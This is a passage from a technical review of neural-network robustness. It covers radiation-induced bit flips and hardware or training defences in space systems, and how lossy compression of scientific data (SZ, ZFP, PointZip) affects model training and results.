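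For stored weights, reloading from a protected copy is often a simpler remedy than fault-aware training. If a satellite reloaded the example model once a day, it would rarely have more than one or two wrong bits under normal conditions. But in the extreme solar event, up to nine bits would flip every second, and even hourly reloading would let about 33,000 errors build up. Fault-aware training is more useful in that case, and also for errors in intermediate values, which reloading can't repair.

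Ma and Bloom add a step that repairs corrupted weights while the network is running. Their training pushes each row of weights towards a pattern that 32 fixed cosine waves can describe. A badly corrupted weight then stands out from the pattern, and the program replaces it with a value estimated from the others in its row. They tested this on six networks that predict numbers, including one that estimates the distances of galaxies from their colours. The protected networks typically withstood about twice as many flipped bits as unprotected ones before their error rose by 5%.

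An error-correcting code, which stores a few check bits with each word of memory and can repair one flipped bit in it, managed a factor of 1.62. But when few bits had flipped, the code usually gave the lower error, and the flip rates in orbit make this the normal case. Even the most sensitive unprotected network needed 0.063% of its bits to flip before its typical error rose by 5%. That would take about 370 years at the geostationary rate in the table and 21 months at Ma and Bloom's own rate, but only 90 minutes in the extreme solar event. (These are medians, so they don't rule out a single unlucky flip that does serious harm.)

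### Safe-NEureka

Tedeschi and colleagues protect the calculation itself with Safe-NEureka, a design for an accelerator with 16 processing units and two modes. In performance mode, the two halves of the array process different parts of an image. In redundancy mode, both halves do the same calculation, one of them a clock cycle later so that a brief disturbance is unlikely to corrupt both in the same way. If the outputs differ, the chip discards them and repeats that part of the calculation. Two copies are enough because the chip only has to detect an error, whereas triple redundancy has to identify which copy is right.

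The small controller that directs the work has three copies in both modes. Both halves receive the same weights, so comparing their outputs would not reveal a weight that was already wrong in memory. An error-correcting code with seven check bits for every 32 bits of data handles such errors.

The team injected 100,000 simulated faults in each of several tests. In the original design, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% in redundancy mode. Most of the remaining errors came from faults in the voting and error-correction circuits. The table compares the overhead of redundancy mode with that of the training methods.

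| Method | Measured benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-aware training | 1.5 to 3 times as many flips tolerated at 1% accuracy loss | Extra training and protected 32-bit values |
| Ma and Bloom's repair | About twice as many flipped weight bits before error rises by 5% | Extra computing, and 12% more error without faults on one of six tasks |
| Safe-NEureka, redundancy mode | About 96% fewer wrong results | 15% more chip area, 48% lower speed, 53% lower energy efficiency |
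| Safe-NEureka, performance mode | Protected memory and controller only | The same extra area, 5% lower speed, 11% lower energy efficiency |

The benefits in the table are not directly comparable, because Vinck and colleagues counted wrong labels, while Tedeschi and colleagues counted any wrong number that reached memory, even if it would not have changed a label. Still, Safe-NEureka offers stronger protection, because it restores the exact result instead of making errors less harmful.

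A satellite that has to steer away from debris could use redundancy mode for that task and performance mode for sorting cloudy images, where an occasional mistake matters less. But the design requires a new chip, so fault-aware training is more practical for a satellite with a commercial processor. Engineers could also use fault-aware training on a chip like Safe-NEureka.

### What software faults leave out

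Lange, Vinck and their colleagues injected faults by changing numbers in a program that otherwise ran normally. This method costs little, and anyone can repeat it with the same bit flips. Greco and colleagues consider it fairly accurate for main memory but less realistic for computing cores and control logic, which software can barely access. Tedeschi and colleagues injected faults into an unprotected controller and found a failure that flipping bits in a weight file would never produce. A corrupted counter could end a loop early, so the chip skipped part of the work and delivered a wrong result as if it had finished.

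Tedeschi and colleagues could do this because they simulated the circuit itself. They used small layers because such simulations are slow. The simulations also require the chip's design, which makers of commercial chips rarely publish. A particle beam exposes every part of the chip in its path, including parts the experimenters don't know about. But *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) points out that a beam test reveals little about how a fault spreads inside the chip.

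Many satellites use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can define after manufacture. An FPGA stores its circuit layout in memory. The common type uses SRAM, which is fast but vulnerable to radiation, and an upset in this memory can rewire the circuit until someone rewrites the layout. Antunes and Podobas (2026), in *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions*, say that these chips therefore need redundant circuits and frequent rewriting of the layout, known as scrubbing. FPGAs that store the layout in flash memory are largely immune to this fault.

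Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, exposed a board with an SRAM-based chip to a proton beam while the board repeatedly classified ten CIFAR-10 photographs. Classification stopped seven times, and recovery required anything from restarting a program to switching the power off and on. In two other events, the board kept running but gave wrong answers. In one, it classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the ten photographs showed a bird. The answers arrived at the normal pace, and the system log, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The errors continued until a scheduled reload interrupted them.

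If a cloud detector failed in this way and got stuck on "cloudy", the satellite would delete every image while appearing healthy. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the model's answers. For instance, a satellite could run the model on a few stored images with known labels at regular intervals.

All nine events began during runs with a beam wide enough to cover the separate memory chip and other parts of the board, rather than during runs with a narrower beam aimed at the processor. This suggests that testing the processor alone would have missed them. But the wide-beam runs came last, when the board had already received more radiation, so the memory chip may not have been the cause.

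### Neutrons and a spiking network

In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) combined a beam test with fault injection, which let them check one against the other. They tested ODIN, a spiking network, in which artificial neurons exchange short pulses instead of continuous numbers. ODIN can adjust the strengths of its connections, or synapses, while it runs. The team built it on a flash-based FPGA so that upsets would not rewire the circuit, and made three copies of the communication and control circuits. They then streamed images of handwritten digits to the chip under a neutron beam.

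With learning switched off, they counted 492 flipped bits in the synapse memory after 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre. The ratio is the memory's cross-section, the effective target area that it presents to the beam:

σ = 492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm²

Spread over 262,144 bits, this is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit, close to the value for ECON-T in a proton beam. The exposure took about seven hours. At the geostationary rate quoted earlier, a memory of this size would need about 1,100 years to collect as many flips, which is why engineers use beams at all. (Satellites mostly encounter protons and heavier ions, so a neutron test is only a partial substitute.)

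Only 3.9% of the synapse memory was in use, so about three relevant bits flipped per hour. In runs of about 20 minutes, accuracy stayed near 82% with or without learning. Accuracy dropped suddenly in two of six longer runs, which lasted about four hours each and all had learning on.

By then only about a dozen relevant bits would have flipped in each run. When Nijsink and colleagues simulated flips in the synapses at the measured rate, accuracy mostly declined gradually, over tens or hundreds of hours. They conclude that the sudden drops probably involved faults outside the synapse memory, which their simulation did not include. Using the measured rate made the number of flips realistic, but the simulation did not reproduce the most serious failures.

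This also weakens the paper's case for learning as an alternative to triple redundancy that needs less hardware. Learning required 21% more of one main type of logic circuit, whereas tripling the memory would have raised it from 36 to 108 KB. In the simulation, learning slowed the loss of accuracy and sometimes reversed part of it. In the beam test, both sudden drops in accuracy occurred with learning on, and there were no long runs without it for comparison. Learning may have had no effect on the drops, or it may have made them worse by adjusting healthy synapses to fit corrupted signals.

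## Training on data that were compressed with loss

Lossy compression is a corruption that scientists introduce on purpose, and they can often limit in advance how much it changes each value. (It can change nearly all of them, so an attack on one pixel is a poor stand-in for it.)

Researchers compress data because the volume is so large. *PointZip* (Li, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a global climate simulation with a grid spacing of about one kilometre. The supercomputer took 74.1 seconds to simulate three hours of weather, then 82.2 seconds to write a single snapshot to storage.

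### Why lossless compression saves little

Lossless compression programs such as gzip exploit repetition, and floating-point measurements contain little of it. For example, the neighbouring temperatures 287.4136 and 287.4519 share their first four digits, but their last digits are almost random. If 16 of the 32 bits in each number are random, no lossless program can shrink the file by more than a factor of two.

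Zhao, Di and colleagues (2021), in *SDRBench*, tested five lossless compressors on four scientific datasets. The compression ratios (original size divided by compressed size) were between 1.0 and 3.3. For the pressure data from a simulated hurricane, the best lossless ratio was 2.1, while the lossy compressor SZ reached 58.

### How SZ and ZFP work

Unlike the network on the ECON-T chip, SZ guarantees a maximum error for every value. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *SZ3*, describe its main steps:

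1. Predict: the program estimates each value from neighbours that it has already processed. On a flat grid, a common estimate adds the values to the left and above, then subtracts the one diagonally between them.
2. Quantize: it divides the prediction error by twice the error bound and rounds the result to a whole number of steps.
3. Encode: it gives the most common step numbers the shortest codes, and then a lossless compressor removes any repeated patterns.

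With x for the true value, p for the prediction and ε for the error bound, the stored step k and the restored value x̂ are

k = round[ (x − p) / 2ε ]

x̂ = p + 2εk

Suppose the prediction is 10.30, the true value is 10.47 and the error bound is 0.05. The prediction is off by 0.17, or 1.7 steps of 0.10, which the program rounds to 2 and stores. The restored value is 10.30 + 0.20 = 10.50, which is wrong by 0.03. Rounding adds an error of at most half a step, or 0.05, so the error never exceeds the bound. The program stores values separately if their predictions are too far off.

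The savings come from the third step. In smooth data most predictions are good, so most of the stored numbers are 0. If 90% are 0 and the rest are split evenly between 1 and −1, an ideal code needs about 0.57 bits per value. If each value originally took 32 bits, the compression ratio is about 56. *Can Deep Neural Networks Improve Compression of Very Large Scientific Data?* (2026) notes that many compressors with error bounds predict values and store the errors in this way.

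ZFP, the other widely used program, transforms small blocks of data instead of predicting values one by one. Each block has four values per dimension, or 16 in a two-dimensional grid. ZFP puts the values on a common scale, converts them to integers, and replaces them with coefficients that describe coarse and fine variation within the block. In smooth data the fine coefficients are close to zero, and ZFP drops their least significant bits. Zhao and colleagues found ZFP 10% to 100% faster than SZ. ZFP's largest error tended to be far below the user's error bound, so it often used more space than the bound required.

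### Three kinds of error bound

Users can state the bound in three ways:

- Absolute: |x̂ − x| ≤ ε, the same limit for every value, in the units of the data.
- Value-range relative: |x̂ − x| ≤ ε × (largest value − smallest value), a fixed fraction of the range of the whole dataset.
- Pointwise relative: |x̂ − x| ≤ ε|x|, a fixed fraction of each value.

The choice of error bound matters most when a few values are far larger than the rest. In one cosmological simulation in SDRBench, dark matter density reaches 13,779, but 99% of the values are below about 10.5. A value-range relative bound of 0.1% would allow an error of 13.8, which is larger than almost every value in the file. A pointwise bound of 1% would allow an error of 0.1 on a density of 10 and 138 on the densest point. SZ can enforce a pointwise bound by compressing the logarithms of the data with an absolute bound.

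### Seventeen ways to reduce training data

*Understanding The Effectiveness of Lossy Compression in Machine Learning Training Sets* (Underwood, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 data reduction methods, including lossless compressors, several modes of SZ and ZFP, rounding 64-bit numbers to 32 bits, and keeping only a sample of the rows. The abstract mentions seven applications, but the paper lists six, two of which are the same tumour problem at different sizes.

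| Application | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature of superconductors | Random forest | Quality fell gradually with SZ but suddenly with ZFP |
| Advertisements and online "buzz" (two datasets) | Support vector machines | Tested with one bound for the whole table |
| Whether a drug treats a tumour (two sizes) | Convolutional network | SZ ratio of 202 with a bound of 0.01% of the value range |
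| X-ray images from detector data | Encoder and decoder network | SZ ratio of 40 with the same bound |

The main finding is that modern lossy compressors improved the compression ratio 50 to 100 times for a quality loss of 1% or less. SZ and ZFP usually gave a better trade-off than sampling, although sampling is common in machine learning. With ZFP, quality dropped suddenly, so a slightly looser error bound can ruin a model that had seemed safe.

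The X-ray network reconstructs images from data taken at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, and its developers judge it by its mean squared error against a slower conventional method. Its result is harder to interpret because the compression ratio of 40 comes from a test of transfer speed that did not report image quality at each ratio. With an error bound ten times tighter, the ratio was only 11. This is not enough evidence to say that X-ray data can be compressed 50-fold without harm.

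The meaning of a 1% loss also depends on the measure used. The tumour study used accuracy, but Underwood and colleagues point out that medical studies more often use measures such as precision or sensitivity. If 5% of the cases were positive, a one-point drop in accuracy could mean missing a fifth of the positive cases.

The study's most useful advice is to bound each column of a table separately, as a fraction of that column's range. If one column runs from 0 to 1,000 and another from 0 to 1, a bound of 1% of the whole table's range allows an error of 10, which is ten times the second column's entire range. Separate bounds allow errors of 10 in the first column and 0.01 in the second. Treating the table as a single block gave worse results in every configuration tested.

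### What a bound on each value leaves out

Even a well-chosen error bound limits errors only in the stored values. Scientists often need quantities computed from these values, and the errors in those quantities can be much larger.

Small errors in compressed values can cause large errors in their derivatives. If compression changes each value by at most ε, the slope between two neighbouring points a distance h apart can be wrong by up to 2ε/h. Suppose the temperatures at two points one kilometre apart are 20.00 and 20.10 degrees, and ε is 0.05 degrees. The restored values could both be 20.05, which removes the slope, or they could be 19.95 and 20.15, which doubles it. A finer grid makes the relative error worse, because the true difference between neighbours shrinks while ε stays the same.

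Compression with a bound on the error can erase rare features when they are faint. A storm's peak keeps its height to within the bound, but an arc of light 0.04 above its background can vanish completely if the bound is 0.05. The average error hardly changes, because most of the image contains no arc.

Labels computed from the compressed data can be completely wrong even when the error in each value is within the bound. If a program marks every point where the slope exceeds 0.15 degrees per kilometre, it should not mark the pair of temperatures above, but it does because compression has doubled the slope.

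### A flame with wrong labels

Chung, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *The Bearable Lightness of Big Data*, measured this effect in a simulated jet of burning hydrogen. One snapshot of the full simulation is slightly over 100 GB. They compressed part of it with SZ under pointwise relative bounds and trained a convolutional network to classify each cell as premixed flame, non-premixed flame, pure fuel, pure air, or unburned mixture.

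The correct classes come from a formula that uses the values and gradients of the flow. When the team applied it to compressed data, 9.3% of the labels were wrong with a 10% bound and 19.9% with a 40% bound. Most of the visible damage at the 10% bound was in the flame regions, where the formula depends on gradients.

They then tested the networks on uncompressed data. Networks trained without compression had an accuracy of 87%, averaged over the five classes. With compressed inputs but labels from the original data, accuracy stayed at about that level for bounds up to 20%, at which the files were 13 times smaller. With labels computed from the compressed data, it did so only for bounds up to 10%, at which the files were 11 times smaller.

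When the error bound exceeded 20%, the network trained on the wrong labels never recognised pure fuel. This class was probably affected most because the pointwise bound allows errors in proportion to each value. One input, the mixture fraction, is 1 in pure fuel and 0 in pure air, so a 40% bound allows an error of 0.4 in fuel and none in air.

The team's average gives each class equal weight, so losing one class completely lowers the average by up to 20 points. Counting correct cells instead could have hidden the loss if fuel filled only a small part of the volume. The safest remedy is to compute the labels before compression and store them with the compressed data. The labels take up much less space than the inputs.

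### Compression before training, at use, or both

The flame network was trained on compressed data and then used on originals. Other networks are trained on originals and used on compressed data, for example when an archive switches to lossy storage after training. Underwood and colleagues tested a third arrangement, in which the data are compressed for both training and use.

| Training data | Data at use | Main risk |
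|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Original | The network learns compression errors or wrong labels |
| Original | Compressed | The inputs contain patterns that were absent from training |
| Compressed | Compressed in the same way | The detail is missing from both |
| Compressed | Compressed differently | The network has adjusted to the wrong errors |

A mismatch between the training data and the data a network later receives can do harm even when little information is lost, as happened when the noise-trained ImageNet classifier received noisy photographs saved as JPEGs. Archives compressed with SZ and ZFP can be mismatched even at the same error bound, because the two programs distribute their errors differently. Anyone who trains a network on compressed data should therefore record the compression program and its settings as well as the error bound.

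Applying a network trained on original data to compressed data can also be harmless. *Video Compression for Spatiotemporal Earth System Data* (2025) describes satellite images stored as video, so that the compressor can exploit similarities between dates. Three networks trained on the original images mapped land cover from the compressed ones without retraining. Compression shrank the dataset from 525 GB to 2.1 GB, and one network's test accuracy fell from 71.46% to 71.43%. For another network, a validation score that weights rare and common land types equally did not change.

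A second satellite dataset was harder to compress, partly because clouds cause sudden changes between dates. A network that predicts the next image did slightly but measurably worse at a compression ratio of 38. Land cover is probably an easy case, because large fields and forests remain recognisable when fine detail disappears.

### Weather forecasts and a volcanic plume

Li, Mazumder and colleagues tested the same kind of mismatch with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that many forecasting networks are trained on. ERA5 includes ten alternative versions of the weather, made by varying the measurements within their uncertainty. PointZip uses the spread of these versions at each place and time as the error bound. It compresses the data with JPEG2000, an image format, and stores corrections wherever the error exceeds the bound.

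For the most widely used variables, this gave a compression ratio of 69, enough to fit 40 years of data into 4 terabytes. The team calls the result "statistically lossless", which slightly overstates its accuracy. If the compression error were independent and as large as the spread, the total uncertainty would rise by 41%. The bound also applies to each value separately, so it doesn't guarantee accurate derivatives.

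The team gave the compressed data to Aurora, an existing weather network, and compared PointZip with other compressors. They adjusted the other compressors' bounds until the files had about the same total size. They also used the compressed winds in a conventional simulation of 50,000 air parcels released near the Bezymianny volcano in Russia. The table's last column gives the agreement between the resulting map of parcels and one made with the original winds. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

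| Compressor | Rise in forecast error, 6 hours | Rise in forecast error, 24 hours | Agreement of parcel maps, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointZip | 0.40% | 0.07% | 0.804 |
| EBCC | 0.27% | 0.07% | 0.875 |
| HPEZ | 0.40% | 0.07% | 0.797 |
| SPERR | 4.03% | 0.34% | 0.791 |
| SZ3 | 87.4% | 21.0% | 0.335 |
| SZ | 117% | 39.2% | 0.017 |

With PointZip the forecasts barely changed, but the parcel maps agreed much less well after a week, which checking only the forecasts would not have shown. Small errors in the wind push a parcel into slightly different air, where the wind differs again, so the errors build up along its path.

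The choice of measure also matters. At six hours, the average forecast error with SZ more than doubled, yet a score for the location of weather features fell only from 0.998 to 0.990. SZ needed very loose error bounds to match PointZip's file size, so these results don't show that it is a bad compressor in general. Liang and colleagues had already reported that an older version of SZ leaves artifacts at loose bounds.

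The team used compressed winds from Hurricane Milton, a Category 5 storm in October 2024, to compute divergence, a derivative-based measure of how strongly air flows apart. PointZip had slightly larger errors than EBCC and SPERR, although it had beaten SPERR in the forecasts. The best compressor therefore depends on the later analysis. *D-CNN and VQ-VAE Autoencoders for Compression and Denoising* (Hejazi, Chand and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for X-ray scans of sandstone compressed with neural networks.

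### How much loss a network can absorb

One useful yardstick for the effect of compressing training data is how much a network's results vary without compression. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Lossy Compression on Neural Generative Surrogate Modeling*, trained networks to imitate two simulations of mixing fluids. The networks take the starting conditions and produce fields such as density and pressure, so compression affected the answers they learned from, as in the flame study with wrong labels.

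The team first trained five networks on the original data with different random starts. They counted compression as harmless if the results of a network trained on compressed data stayed within the spread of those five networks' results. To choose ZFP's error bound, they measured one network's average error on each training example and loosened the bound until the compression error approached that level. They reasoned that removing detail the network can't learn would do no harm.

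This gave a compression ratio of 23.7 for the first simulation, and the results stayed within the spread. At a ratio of 32 they were clearly outside it, with the greatest damage in the pressure field and visible errors in the total mass. For the second simulation, however, a ratio of 39 was still safe. A ratio that is safe for one dataset can be harmful for another, even with similar physics and the same type of network. The team compared whole distributions of errors across test simulations because a single average can hide outputs that have become much worse.

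The method sets the bound using a particular network, so compression can remove detail that this network missed but a better one might have learned. That loss is acceptable in a temporary training copy but risky if the compressed files are the only archive. Compression cut training time by up to a factor of three on a slow file system, but on the fastest one the original data loaded faster because decompression took too long.

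### Rare gravitational lenses

An average can hide losses on rare objects. The clearest sign of this comes from the search for gravitational lenses in Euclid space telescope images, only about one in 10,000 of which shows a lens. In *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Enhancing deep-learning models*, Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained on images in FITS, the standard astronomical format, with networks trained on JPEG copies. JPEG stores each colour in 8 bits, so faint differences in brightness can disappear. One network used visible light only, and the other used colour images that included infrared light.

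Average precision covers the whole ranked list of candidates, but the astronomers could inspect only about 70,000, so they cared more about how many of those were lenses. They estimated that number from a test set weighted to resemble the full survey.

| Network | Training images | Average precision | Lenses among the top 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | FITS | 0.595 | 11,704 |
| Visible light | JPEG | 0.573 | about 11,230 |
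| Colour | FITS | 0.297 | 11,491 |
| Colour | JPEG | 0.326 | about 10,880 |

For the colour network, JPEG raised average precision by 9.4% but lowered the number of lenses found by 5.3%. A survey that chose the format by average precision would have found about 600 fewer lenses.

The size of that loss is uncertain. The test set had 19,999 images without a lens, and each counted as 3,300 to represent the whole survey. By that count, the top 70,000 contained only about 18 different images without a lens, so a few changes in their ranking could noticeably shift the result. Both networks did worse with JPEG at this depth, which is some evidence that the loss is real, but they were tested on the same images. Training each network several times, as the fluid study did, would show whether the difference is larger than chance. Fogliardi and colleagues chose FITS for the final search.
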